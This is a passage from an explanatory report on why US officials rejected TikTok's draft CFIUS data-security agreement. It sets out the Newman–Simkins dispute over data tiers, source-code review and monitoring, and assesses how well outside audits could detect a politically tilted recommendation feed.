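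Yu's allegation is the most serious that any of these insiders made, and it has the least support. ByteDance did have a party committee, as the Commerce Department pointed out in 2020, but that does not confirm that the committee had a login. Neither Ryan nor the people whose interviews Newman summarised in paragraph 119 described anything like the "god credential". The "Master Admin" mentioned on the leaked recordings sounds similar, but that was a ByteDance engineer, and the director who used the phrase did not connect it to the party.

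## The CFIUS review and the agreement it rejected

In the summer of 2022, as ByteDance's auditors were looking up reporters' IP addresses, the company was close to finishing a long negotiation with the US government over how to keep Americans' data away from its staff. Officials rejected the resulting agreement in March 2023. Two sworn declarations from 2024, both in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume II of II*, give the fullest public account of why. David Newman, the Justice Department official who described Lark's search tools, wrote one for the government. Christopher Simkins, who once represented the Justice Department on CFIUS and later co-founded a cybersecurity company, wrote the other in response as TikTok's expert.

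### From the questionnaire to the referral

CFIUS sent ByteDance its questionnaire on 15 October 2019 and met the company that November and the following March. At the committee's request, ByteDance filed a formal notice of the Musical.ly purchase on 27 May 2020. The committee began a 45-day review on 16 June, and ByteDance offered two sets of safeguards in July.

On 30 July, CFIUS told ByteDance that neither offer was sufficient. It said it would open a further 45-day investigation and expected to send the case to the president, but it also invited more information. It then referred the case on 1 August, which left ByteDance almost no time to improve its offer. The committee had been asking questions for more than nine months, however, so it may already have made up its mind.

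The referral ended CFIUS's role under the statute. Newman pointed out that the later talks therefore fell outside the committee's procedures, including its confidentiality rules. TikTok continued to describe the talks as being with CFIUS, and many of the same agencies took part, including the Treasury and the Justice Department.

### The talks of 2021 and 2022

On 6 November 2020, six days before Trump's original deadline for a sale, ByteDance and TikTok submitted a term sheet that for the first time proposed a separate entity for trust and safety in the United States. They sent an updated version in January 2021, and the Biden administration took up the talks.

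Newman counted dozens of meetings and video conferences and scores of drafts. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations and 15 email exchanges in which officials asked questions, and the D.C. Circuit repeated those figures. Officials also held separate discussions for two years with Oracle, which would do much of the work under the proposed agreement. Both sides described the talks as serious, and Newman wrote that ByteDance's concessions had given officials reason to think the talks could succeed.

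TikTok submitted its last draft on 23 August 2022. It lacked some annexes, which officials were still asking ByteDance for in October. In late November ByteDance asked for a meeting about its new US subsidiary, and the Treasury answered that the draft was still under review.

Several events in those months made approval less likely. ByteDance admitted on 22 December that employees had tracked journalists, and a week later President Biden signed a ban on using TikTok on government devices. The Justice Department was still considering the draft in February 2023. That month its deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said she "would not advise anybody" to use the app, according to a House committee's chronology in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I of II*.

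### What the agreement would have changed

TikTok U.S. Data Security (TTUSDS) would have managed the American app's daily operations and guarded its data. Its board would have had three directors with no ties to ByteDance or the rest of TikTok. The government would have approved the directors and key managers, and the directors would have owed a legal duty to the government, not to ByteDance. According to Newman, officials would also have had a say over hiring, to keep out people with past ties to ByteDance. TTUSDS would still have been a wholly owned subsidiary of TikTok Inc., and so of ByteDance.

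**Three tiers of data.** The draft sorted information about American users by how freely TTUSDS could send it to ByteDance.

| Tier | Example | Could ByteDance receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected Data | A user's password, or the list of videos she has watched | Only under "Limited Access Protocols" |
| Excepted Data | A scrambled version of her phone number, used to direct her login to the US system | Yes |
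| Public Data | A video she has posted for everyone to see | Yes |

TTUSDS would have kept Protected Data in Oracle's US cloud, deleted copies held abroad, and erased each item within 18 months of its creation. The protocols covered cases such as a suicide attempt, a terrorist emergency or a lawsuit.

**Oracle's inspection of the code.** Under the proposed agreement, ByteDance's engineers would have continued to write TikTok's source code. They would have delivered each change to a secure site run by Oracle, which would have inspected it before releasing it to American users. A separate Source Code Inspector would have checked Oracle's work. The recommendation engine would have run in Oracle's cloud, where, according to Simkins, TTUSDS would have trained it.

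The agreement would have let the government order a "temporary stop" of the app in the United States for certain listed violations. TikTok called this power a kill switch. The violations included releasing code that Oracle had not reviewed, preventing Oracle from inspecting the code, and failing to pay Oracle. Simkins wrote that a stop had to take effect within three days, and that if TikTok disobeyed, officials could tell Oracle to cut off users' access. He knew of no other CFIUS agreement with a unilateral remedy on this scale. The government could also have imposed fines.

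### What TikTok built without a signature

TikTok did not wait for an answer. It had created TTUSDS three months before it submitted the last draft, and it put several other parts of the plan into effect under the name Project Texas. According to the D.C. Circuit's summary of TikTok's evidence, the company did the following:

- separated TTUSDS employees from other TikTok staff
- moved the US version of the platform into a cloud environment run by Oracle
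- gave Oracle full access to the source code, and had Oracle and TTUSDS review ByteDance's updates
- made TTUSDS responsible for deploying the recommendation engine in the United States and for signing off on decisions to promote or demote videos there

TikTok said in its 2024 challenge to the divestiture law that it had spent more than $2 billion on the project.

Oracle had begun reviewing TikTok's source code by May 2023, nine months after the last draft of the agreement, according to TIME's *TikTok CEO Says Oracle Has Begun Reviewing Its Source Code*.

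Newman avoided the name Project Texas because it described a voluntary effort and did not cover everything in the draft agreement. TikTok could hire staff and move servers on its own, but it needed a signed agreement to give the government the power to approve directors, impose contractual fines or order a shutdown. Evidence of gaps in Project Texas therefore does not directly show how well the agreement would have worked.

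### Whether data would still have reached China

Newman's most basic objection was that some American data would still have gone to ByteDance. He called Excepted Data "a large loophole", partly because users could agree to have their data treated as Excepted, which would have left a national security decision to individual users.

He also wrote that TikTok would have sent Protected Data to China at regular intervals to update the source code. He listed data from creators, business metrics, engineering data and online shopping data, among other things. Simkins replied that this was "simply not true", because the draft barred ByteDance from having Protected Data for any purpose, including developing code, except as the protocols allowed. Even anonymised records of individual users counted as Protected Data. Simkins wrote that the exceptions were narrow and needed the government's consent.

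In describing the draft, the D.C. Circuit wrote that ByteDance could have received Protected Data only through the protocols, which supports Simkins. Newman's list looks more like a list of Excepted Data, so he may have used the wrong label. But the court also wrote that Excepted Data included whatever users had authorised TikTok to share with its affiliates. This supports Newman's point about consent, which Simkins had disputed.

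Simkins had a stronger answer on phone numbers. TTUSDS would have "hashed" them, using a formula to turn each number into a code. If the formula includes a secret key, an outsider who sees only the code has almost no way to recover the number. Simkins noted that the US government protects some of its own sensitive data this way, and that Newman had not addressed hashing.

The protection depends on who holds the key. Someone with the key could hash every possible American phone number and look for matches. These numbers have ten digits, so there are at most 10 billion, and checking them all at a million a second would take less than three hours. Simkins acknowledged assuming an attacker without the key, but did not say who would hold it. Even with the key, the attacker would learn which numbers belonged to American TikTok accounts, not what those people had watched or written.

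Newman also argued that removing names does not make data safe. He cited a 2019 study which found that 15 facts about a person, such as age and postcode, were enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. If Simkins was right that anonymised records stayed in the United States, the study has little bearing on the draft. Newman also cited a world map of users' combined movements that a fitness app published in 2018, which researchers used to find military bases. This example is harder to dismiss because the draft would have let ByteDance receive some combined figures, though Simkins described them as business metrics with no user information attached.

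Newman thought the Limited Access Protocols let ByteDance receive data for so many reasons that nobody could make sure it used the data only for legitimate ends. Simkins answered that ByteDance could not have fetched anything itself. TTUSDS would have released specific records under written rules the government had approved in advance. This would have prevented bulk collection, but someone at ByteDance could still have kept a copy of a record received for a lawsuit and used it for something else.

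### Whether TTUSDS would have been independent

Newman doubted that a subsidiary could resist its owner. ByteDance had told officials that it expected TTUSDS to meet frequently with the rest of TikTok to keep the American app in line with the global one. It had also told them that TTUSDS staff would keep using Lark. ByteDance would also have kept two of the five seats on the board of TikTok Inc., the company directly above TTUSDS.

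Newman and Simkins disagreed about how that board would have worked. Newman wrote that it could not meet without ByteDance, and that some decisions would have needed ByteDance's vote. Simkins, citing section 4.3 of the draft, wrote that it specifically required only one director to be present, the chair of TTUSDS, who could also veto matters affecting compliance. A decision needed a majority of the directors in office, so ByteDance's two directors could not have passed anything on a five-member board without another member's support.

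Simkins's main reply was that this board had little to do with security, because TTUSDS would have controlled the app and the data. He compared the plan to arrangements that the Defense Department makes when a foreign-owned company does classified work in the United States. Under those arrangements, American directors approved by the government decide which contacts between the company and its foreign parent are acceptable, and regular meetings with the parent are normal. He said the government had used similar provisions in hundreds of agreements, usually with at least one director from the foreign parent, whereas TTUSDS would have had none.

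Newman thought the comparison failed because the companies' motives differ. A defence contractor that breaks its agreement can lose valuable government contracts, so it has a commercial reason to comply, but a company under pressure from Beijing might put the state's wishes ahead of its profits. Simkins replied that the government had accepted such arrangements even when it had negative intelligence about the foreign parent's intentions. He did not name the companies involved, and many of these agreements are confidential, so readers cannot judge how similar the cases were.

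He wrote that the draft's limits on Protected Data would have applied to any software TTUSDS used, including Lark, and that he found no sign in the record of officials asking to ban such tools. This is a fair criticism of the negotiators if they considered Lark a serious danger. But a rule against putting user data in chats would have been hard to enforce because employees had routinely done so.

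TTUSDS would also have depended on ByteDance to develop TikTok. TTUSDS's directors could have refused to release a suspicious update, but ByteDance engineers, many of them in China, would still have written later updates.

### Whether Oracle could review the code

In 2022, ByteDance told officials that TikTok's source code contained 2 billion lines. Newman compared this with about 50 million for Windows and 10 million for Zoom. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review all of TikTok's code, even if ByteDance stopped changing it.

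To review 2 billion lines in three years, Oracle would have to check about 1.8 million lines a day, without weekends. At that pace, it would review a codebase the size of Windows in about four weeks. But ByteDance regularly changed the code to add and alter features. If it rewrote more than about 0.6% of the lines each week, reviewing the new lines would take up all of Oracle's time, and it would never finish the old ones. Newman didn't say how much of the code changed, but he concluded that "perfect review would be an impossibility".

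Simkins called the comparison "apples to oranges". Windows and Zoom run on a user's device, while the 2 billion lines included all the software on TikTok's servers. TikTok's iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of the total. A fairer comparison was Google, whose entire code base had reportedly reached 2 billion lines almost ten years earlier.

He also disputed the idea that reviewing code means reading every line of it. As he described the usual practice, reviewers do several things:

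1. They get an inventory of the code's components from the developer, which serves as a map.
2. They compare any free public software that the developer has copied with the published original, and look only at the differences. If ByteDance had copied a 100,000-line library and altered 12 lines, the comparison would find the 12.
3. They run automated scans over the rest for suspicious patterns.
4. They read selected parts by hand.
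5. They run the finished program in an isolated environment and watch what it does.
6. They compare each later update with the version they have already reviewed.

Simkins said he had organised reviews of systems at least as large as TikTok's while in government. He also noted that the draft would have committed Oracle to finishing its first review within 180 days. At the pace of the three-year estimate, Oracle would have covered only about 16% of the code by then, so it must have planned a different kind of review, a narrower one or a much larger team. Newman did not say what method Oracle had assumed, so the three-year estimate is hard to interpret.

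Simkins had the better argument about whether a useful review was feasible, since Newman did not discuss any of these methods. But a capable intelligence service would avoid known malicious code patterns. It might make a small change that looked like an ordinary mistake, which an automated scan could miss. Newman was right that Oracle could not guarantee that it would find such a change in 2 billion lines of code.

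In addition to code review, the draft agreement would have had Oracle control the network, log the traffic and block unexpected connections. Hidden code that copied user data would therefore have had to go unnoticed in review and then get the data past Oracle. The network controls would have been less help against someone changing which videos Americans saw, because that would not have required sending anything out.

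Newman also argued that even a flawless code review would not show how employees used legitimate features. TikTok routinely heats chosen videos, and employees could promote propaganda the same way. Simkins answered that each heating campaign had an identification number, and that TTUSDS would have had to approve it before any American saw the videos. Oracle and an outside monitor would then have compared the records with TikTok's written policies. These checks would have addressed the worry about an employee in Beijing heating videos alone, but they would have been less effective against a campaign with a plausible commercial purpose.

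### Whether anyone would have noticed a violation

Newman compared TikTok with a hypothetical case in which a Chinese company invests in an American business beside a military base. CFIUS could bar Chinese citizens from the site and require a fence, a guard who checks identity cards, a logbook and a camera to enforce the ban. A forbidden visitor would be easy to recognise. But he argued that permitted and forbidden transfers of TikTok data would look the same from outside. Oracle might see that data had gone to ByteDance but be unable to tell whether an engineer or an intelligence officer wanted it.

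He added that the government did not have the staff to watch an app of TikTok's size. Kevin Vorndran, then head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, wrote in his own declaration that the bureau had no agents or analysts devoted to monitoring such agreements and would become involved only if another agency asked.

Simkins replied that people outside the government would have done most of the monitoring. Besides Oracle and the Source Code Inspector, TikTok and ByteDance would have paid for a monitor of day-to-day compliance, an auditor the government could call in, and a cybersecurity auditor. Anyone who learned of an actual or possible violation would have had to report it to the government within a day. Officials would mainly have read the reports and decided how to respond, as they did under scores of other agreements.

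This largely answers the complaint about staff, but not Newman's remark that none of these firms could see what ByteDance said to Chinese officials or what it did with data it had properly received. Simkins in effect replied that ByteDance would have received too little data for this to matter, so the dispute again depends on how narrow the exceptions were.

The shutdown power had the same weakness, because officials could use it only if they discovered a violation in time. Newman also objected that officials could not have closed the app simply because intelligence agencies judged it dangerous. Simkins pointed out that the list of violations covered unreviewed code and failures to control access to Protected Data, and that the government alone would have decided whether a violation had occurred. But he did not claim that officials could have acted without a violation.

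### Past conduct and predictions

Newman wrote that any such agreement needs a "baseline level of trust", and that ByteDance did not have it. He gave two kinds of reasons, which deserve different weight.

Some of Newman's reasons concerned what ByteDance had done or been accused of doing. It had admitted tracking journalists. In 2018 its founder, Zhang Yiming, had promised to increase the number of censors from 6,000 to 10,000, though this was for its apps in China. Newman also cited ByteDance's "failure to adhere" to the 2019 settlement on children's privacy. The violation was still only alleged when he wrote, and the 2026 settlement did not prove it.

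His other reasons were predictions. Officials believed that Chinese agents would not fear American fines or prosecutions, that TTUSDS staff in the United States "would not resist demands to comply" if Beijing applied pressure, and that monitors would fail to notice. The public part of the declaration includes no test of these predictions, though they may be sound. The claim about the American staff is especially bold, because the government would have approved their managers.

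Officials rejected the draft because access to Americans' data and manipulation of the feed would have remained possible, and they might not have been able to detect either. None of the public reasons is a finding that ByteDance had given Americans' data to the Chinese state. Long passages of Newman's declaration are secret, including parts of his discussion of trust and monitoring, so the full case may have been stronger. Simkins had not seen those passages.

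The two men were also answering somewhat different questions. Simkins assumed that the threat from ByteDance was high and asked whether the safeguards would work "if implemented as written". He considered any past or ongoing misuse of data by ByteDance irrelevant to that question. Newman asked what would happen if ByteDance did not carry out the agreement as written. A reader can accept most of Simkins's corrections about the text and still share Newman's doubt, because better rules reduce but do not eliminate the need to trust a company.

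### The message of March 2023

On 6 March 2023, Newman and other officials told ByteDance and TikTok that the draft was not enough. The only workable solution they had identified was to sell the US operations to a trusted buyer and to move the source code and the development of the algorithm out of China. They repeated this on 23 March, the day Chew testified before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

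This demand went further than a change of shareholders, because much of the problem officials had described would have remained if a new owner still received its code from engineers in Beijing. Technical experts from both sides met as late as 8 September 2023 to discuss how to take the code out of ByteDance's control, but officials left unconvinced that the company was prepared to do it.

By then Congress was working on its own solution. In the Senate debate of April 2024, Mark Warner, the chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said that anyone who still believed in "traditional mitigation" had not been following TikTok's "long track record of deceit". The divestiture bill became law the next day, and the D.C. Circuit later accepted the government's reasons for rejecting the draft agreement. The White House lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices in August 2026, seven months after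 control of the US business changed hands, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026).

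## Whether a tilted feed could go unnoticed

US officials rejected TikTok's draft agreement partly because they doubted that anyone would notice if Beijing tilted the feed. In a July 2024 declaration in the Supreme Court record, Kevin Vorndran of the FBI wrote that China could aggravate social divisions in America by promoting some TikTok videos and suppressing others, "with little, if any, outward sign of PRC control" (People's Republic of China). He added that the FBI would find it difficult to tell whether users were shown particular videos because of an ordinary commercial decision or a covert Chinese one.

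David Newman of the Justice Department gave an example in which a foreign adversary invades a US ally and Americans start to see videos criticising their country's ties with that ally. The feed would look the same whether the videos were simply popular, TikTok's staff considered them newsworthy, or Beijing had ordered the company to show them.

This argument combines the question of whether outsiders could measure a change in the feed with the question of whether they could find out who caused it. Vorndran's phrase refers to signs of Chinese control, which are harder to find than signs of a tilt. If manipulation leaves no outward sign, a test that finds nothing neither clears TikTok nor counts as evidence of manipulation.

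### Where someone could tilt the feed

If someone at ByteDance wanted Americans to see fewer videos that support Taiwan, deleting those videos would be easy to detect, because anyone who had saved the links could check whether they still worked, as Citizen Lab's researcher did in 2020. The table lists methods that are harder to detect.

| Point | How someone could use it | What outsiders might notice | What it would leave inside the company |
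|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | Leave most Taiwan videos out, so that the engine never scores them | Creators lose most of their views from the feed, though the videos stay on their profiles | Changed selection code or settings |
| Ranking weights | Give less weight to an action that Taiwan videos often attract, such as sharing | Small shifts in many topics at once | A changed number and perhaps a log of who changed it |
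| Training data | Remove examples of people enjoying Taiwan videos, so that the models predict little interest | A gradual decline that looks like waning interest | Altered data, with nothing unusual in the code |
| Heating | Promote videos that criticise Taiwan's government | A few videos get far more views than similar ones | A record of the promotion |
| Filtering | Demote videos that contain certain words | A sharp drop that creators can test by rewording their captions | The rule itself |

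Filtering by keyword is the crudest of these methods and the easiest to expose. Heating is harder to spot because, as Newman pointed out, users see no sign on the screen that staff promoted a video. Altered training data would be harder still to find, even for a reviewer with the full source code, because the code itself would not change.

A hostile change to the ranking weights could be noticed because it would also affect unrelated videos. If sharing counted for less, for example, widely shared cooking videos would also fall in the ranking, and staff might ask why. But companies also adjust such weights for commercial reasons, so a hostile change could pass as routine.

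Employees may notice a tilt that users cannot see. ByteDance had trouble keeping secrets, and recordings of more than 80 internal meetings leaked, so a scheme that needed many people would risk exposure. The risk would be smaller if a single engineer could tilt the feed by changing one setting.

### Why no single user would notice

A TikTok user could miss a tilt in her feed because nobody else receives the same one. If videos about Taiwan became rarer, she might assume that the recommendation algorithm was responding to a few she had skipped. Comparing her feed with a friend's would not settle the question, because his habits are different. Newspaper readers can check for slant more easily, since they all see the same front page and can compare it with a rival paper's.

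TikTok accounts that behave identically still get different feeds. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of accounts that did exactly the same things to measure how much their videos differed. Only a larger difference could be a sign of another cause.

TikTok also orders comments differently for different users. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) trained 20 artificial accounts to appear left-leaning or right-leaning and kept the 17 for which the training had worked, judging by their feeds. They then opened 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 election on these accounts and on five untrained ones. The comments were almost the same across accounts, but their order differed considerably between groups on about a quarter of the videos.

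TikTok's website shows only five or six comments on a screen, so their order largely determines which ones people read. Someone checking for censorship could find every comment still in place and miss a change in their order. Yan and Wu looked closely at five videos and found early evidence that, on some but not all of them, the order favoured comments from an account's own side. Ordinary personalisation would explain this.

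### How many videos a comparison needs

Suppose that 2% of the videos in Americans' feeds are about Taiwan, and that someone reduces this to 1.6%. A user who watches 200 videos a day would then see an average of 3.2 about Taiwan instead of 4. She would see three or fewer on about 43% of days before the change and about 60% after it, so she couldn't tell from any single day whether her feed had been tilted. Americans watched roughly 9 trillion videos on TikTok in 2023, so the same change across all their feeds would remove about 36 billion views of Taiwan videos a year.

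Researchers could detect the change by comparing two large samples, for example from before and after it. The usual formula for the number of videos in each sample is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.02 and 0.016. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size (80% power). The calculation is 7.84 × 0.035344 ÷ 0.000016, or about 17,300 videos in each sample.

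The number of videos needed rises steeply as the tilt gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. About 2,300 videos per sample would be enough to detect a drop in the share from 2% to 1%, but a drop from 2% to 1.9% would require about 300,000.

These figures assume that each video is independent of the others, but videos in a TikTok feed are not. An account that watches one Taiwan video to the end will probably receive more, so 500 videos from one account contain less information than one video from each of 500 accounts. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of videos per account and r measures how alike an account's videos are. With 500 videos per account and an r of only 0.01, the researchers would need about six times as many videos in each sample, or roughly 104,000 from 208 accounts.

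If the researchers' software wrongly marked 1% of unrelated videos as being about Taiwan, the basic requirement would rise from about 17,300 to 27,000. A well-funded team could still meet it, but would have to know which topic to look for and have a sample from before the tilt began.

### Why a gap needs a neutral baseline

A gap between platforms can have several causes. Suppose that videos about Tibet make up 2% of what people see on Instagram and 1% on TikTok. TikTok might be suppressing them, but its users might also post fewer of them or skip them more often. Instagram might be promoting them. Or accounts working for the Chinese state might have posted enough other videos on TikTok to reduce Tibet's share without any help from ByteDance.

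To choose between these explanations, researchers need to compare the feed with what users would have seen if nobody had interfered. That neutral feed does not exist, and outsiders cannot see the recommendation engine's predictions or the pool of videos it considered.

An experiment could rule out some of the alternative explanations. Researchers might have one creator post videos about Taiwan and Japan, matched in style, length and music, and compare how many people saw them. But if viewers skipped the Taiwan videos more often, the recommendation engine would show those videos less even if no one had tilted it. Published audits of TikTok have mostly used weaker comparisons, such as TikTok with another platform or one political party with its rival.

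### The hashtag comparison

In November 2023, TikTok defended itself against accusations of anti-Israel bias by comparing the number of posts under certain hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. The following month, the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online threats, applied the same method to subjects sensitive to China in *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023). The institute collected its counts from TikTok's advertising portal and Instagram's public search pages between 8 and 12 December.

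The institute expected 1.5 to 2 posts on Instagram for every one on TikTok, because Instagram had more users. The ratio was about 2 for hashtags about pop culture and slightly higher for those about US politics. It was much higher for hashtags about the Uyghurs (11.1), Taiwan (15.3) and Tibet (37.7). It was 8.5 for hashtags supporting Ukraine and 6.2 for those supporting Israel, subjects in which the institute thought China also had a strategic interest.

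Hashtags supporting Kashmir's independence from India, by contrast, had over 600 times as many posts on TikTok as on Instagram. One of them, #standwithkashmir, had more than 225 million posts, about ten times as many as all the US political hashtags in the sample combined. The institute found it hard to imagine that this had happened without TikTok's knowledge. But automated accounts or a counting error could also explain such an unusual number. The two platforms are also hard to compare on this subject because TikTok has been banned in India since 2020 and Instagram has not.

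The researchers saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok promoted or demoted content according to China's interests. A critique published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the counts covered every post since each platform began. Instagram started in 2010, seven years before TikTok's international launch, so any subject that people discussed heavily in the early 2010s would have more posts on Instagram.

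The critique used Tibet as its example and cited spikes in American searches for the word in April 2008 and December 2016. Only the 2016 spike supports the argument, because by then Instagram had hundreds of millions of users and TikTok had none abroad, while the 2008 spike came before Instagram existed.

Instagram's head start probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If Instagram had received two Tibet posts for each one on TikTok since 2017, about 95% of its Tibet posts would have to be from before then. The same calculation for posts about the Uyghurs gives 82%, which is hard to believe because their mass detention became a major international story only in 2018. But TikTok was much smaller than Instagram in TikTok's first years, so a fair ratio for that period would be higher than two to one.

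Age differences could account for some of the rest. According to the critique, the largest group of American TikTok users was aged 10 to 19, while Instagram's was 25 to 34. It added that people who were students during the 2008 Tibetan protests may still post about Tibet more than teenagers do. The critique proposed counting only posts from a period when both platforms existed. It acknowledged that its objections did not rule out manipulation of TikTok's algorithm by the company.

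TikTok also objected to the study, although the company had used the same method a month earlier. In NBC News' *TikTok's content on some political subjects aligns with the Chinese government*, a spokesperson said the company had blocked the hashtag "China Virus" because it was hate speech that fuelled violence. This is a reasonable explanation for one missing hashtag, but it does not apply to Tibet or Taiwan.

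The government still used the study in its case. Casey Blackburn, an official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, wrote in a declaration in the Supreme Court record that the study "underscores the concern" about manipulation. The public part of the declaration does not mention the mismatched time windows.

### Searches on China-sensitive topics

*Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, looked at what TikTok shows people who search for these subjects. The researchers created 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, posing as 16-year-olds in the United States. In July 2024 they searched for four terms and tried to collect the first 300 videos for each. Two analysts labelled each video as favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, critical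 of it, neutral or irrelevant, and a third settled disagreements.

| Search term | Critical on TikTok | Critical on Instagram | Critical on YouTube | Irrelevant on TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | 19.6% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 45.6% |
| Tibet | 5.0% | 31.7% | 12.0% | 30.9% |
| Uyghur | 10.7% | 84.0% | 19.0% | 60.3% |
| Xinjiang | 2.3% | 17.3% | 21.7% | 69.3% |

TikTok returned the smallest share of critical videos for all four terms. This is better evidence than the hashtag counts because it shows what a new user would have seen at the time. The researchers had also expected TikTok to return more videos favourable to the party than its rivals did, but the results were mixed. For "Xinjiang", the region where most Uyghurs live, 24% of TikTok's results were favourable, compared with 49% on Instagram and 52.7% on YouTube.

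The size of the gap depends heavily on which platform TikTok is compared with. For "Uyghur", TikTok differs from YouTube by only about eight percentage points but from Instagram by far more, because the two American platforms are themselves 65 points apart. The team also excluded YouTube's short videos, the format closest to TikTok's.

Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledged that TikTok might attract people with different tastes, so they compared the search results with the number of likes. Their TikTok searches had returned 250 favourable videos and only 84 critical ones, even though the critical ones received about four times as many likes on average. They reasoned that a search engine driven by popularity would have shown more critical videos, so something else was probably keeping them out of the results.

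This test is weaker than it appears. It includes only the 84 critical videos that reached the results, and a few very popular ones could raise their average. If TikTok had few critical videos, its search engine might show the popular ones and then fill the list with irrelevant material. The search for "Tiananmen" ran out after 158 videos, which fits a small supply, though suppression could also shorten the list. YouTube showed a milder version of the same mismatch, as favourable videos slightly outnumbered critical ones even though the critical ones averaged more than twice as many likes.

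The researchers' survey of American users, in the same paper, concerns opinions and cannot settle why the search results differed.

A Polish team later repeated the searches on TikTok alone (Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek, 2026, *Algorithm Manipulation*). From July to October 2025, they used six new accounts to record the first 20 results for each term twice a week, about 9,600 in all. For "Xinjiang" (in Polish), 59% of the results were favourable to China and 1% were critical. For "Tiananmen Square massacre", 77% were critical and 6% were favourable.

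The search terms probably explain much of this contrast. Searching for a region's name brings up travel videos, which made up 57% of the Xinjiang results, whereas few admirers of the Chinese government would describe a video with the word "massacre". The American team had searched for "Tiananmen" alone, also the name of a tourist attraction, and 19.6% of its TikTok results were critical.

Krzyśpiak and colleagues considered the low share of criticism under "Xinjiang" a possible sign of bias in the algorithm. They also suggested that TikTok might have deliberately avoided manipulating the Tiananmen results so that it would appear neutral. By that reasoning, either a little criticism or a lot would point to manipulation, so no result could count as evidence against it. The study also had no other platform or earlier period for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of TikTok's ranking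 from the effect of what people had posted.

Its details do suggest another route for Chinese influence. A channel run by a Polish-speaking employee of China Media Group, a state broadcaster, ranked highly in the Xinjiang results, and favourable videos peaked around an official anniversary in September 2025. A government that posts enough travel videos can change the search results on any platform, regardless of who owns it.

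### Audits of political recommendations

The largest of these audits of the For You feed concerned American politics rather than China. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran artificial accounts, known as sock puppets, that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. They trained each partisan account for a day on up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then had it watch whatever the feed offered for six days. Another group of accounts in Georgia received no political training.

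The team started 567 runs between April and November 2024 and kept 323. It dropped runs that TikTok shut down, that lost their connection or that played too few videos. The remaining runs played about 394,000 videos in total. Three language models labelled the politics of each video that had an English transcript, and the team used the majority label.

Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than the Republican ones did. The imbalance appeared in all three states, and most of it came from videos attacking a party.

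To check whether Republican videos were just more popular, the team accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers, and the imbalance remained. But they could not see how long real users watched each video, which is one of the recommendation engine's strongest signals. If people of both parties tended to finish videos attacking Democrats, the engine could have produced this imbalance without anyone intending to favor Republicans.

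If the tilt was deliberate, ByteDance might have been responsible. It had a commercial reason to want Trump elected, because he had reversed his position and opposed a TikTok ban during the campaign. An employee might also have acted alone, or Beijing might have given an order. Ibrahim and colleagues measured what the accounts received, and their figures would fit any of these explanations.

A later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. The researchers ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026 and recorded more than 80,000 different videos. They used a language model to choose which videos each account would watch, like and save, based on its assigned opinion on US politics, vaccines, climate change or whether the Earth is flat. They included cooking as a neutral topic to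 learn how strongly TikTok responds to an ordinary interest.

On US politics, the recommendations drifted towards left-leaning videos, the opposite of the Republican tilt in the 2024 audit. On climate change and vaccines, the feed tended to move accounts towards neutral videos. The comparison with cooking shows that TikTok treats topics differently, but it doesn't show what a politically neutral feed would look like. Pecher and colleagues thought events in the United States might have caused the political drift, since news can change what people post and watch within days.

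The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. The accounts in the earlier audit only watched the recommended videos, while those in the later one also liked and saved the ones that matched their views. The studies also took place about a year apart, so TikTok's recommendation engine or the supply of videos could have changed in between.

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier audits of TikTok and found that the audits' conclusions often held for only a short time. Measuring the difference between feeds in another way could completely change the finding. They also used European privacy law to obtain TikTok's records of the researchers' accounts, and learned that the recommendation engine might have ignored some of those accounts' likes and follows.

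Yan and Wu had a similar problem in their pilot experiment. Watching partisan videos alone did not give their accounts a clear political feed, so they had to make the accounts search for partisan channels first. An audit that did not check for this problem might report that TikTok treated both parties equally, when the recommendation engine had never classified the accounts as partisan.

### TikTok's limits on researchers

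TikTok has some control over how well outsiders can study it. Shortly after the hashtag study appeared, the company disabled the function that had supplied its hashtag counts. In a report the following year, the Network Contagion Research Institute complained that nobody could now replicate its findings. Casey Blackburn wrote that TikTok had removed the trend data for every China-sensitive hashtag in the study without announcing it.

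The timing suggests that TikTok was responding to the study, but that does not mean the study was right, since a company that considered the comparison misleading would also want to stop it. The removal made it impossible to repeat the count with matching time windows, a check that might have cleared TikTok or strengthened the case against it.

TikTok also blocks automated accounts. It needs to in order to stop spam and fake popularity, but the same software blocks researchers' automated accounts too. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue their study until after the January 2025 inauguration, and so cover the days when the divestiture law took effect. They had to stop on 11 November because TikTok had improved its detection.

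A company that can recognise test accounts could also give them a normal feed while tilting everyone else's. None of these audits contains evidence that TikTok did this. Researchers can guard against it by asking real users to donate their viewing histories, but then cannot control what those users watch.

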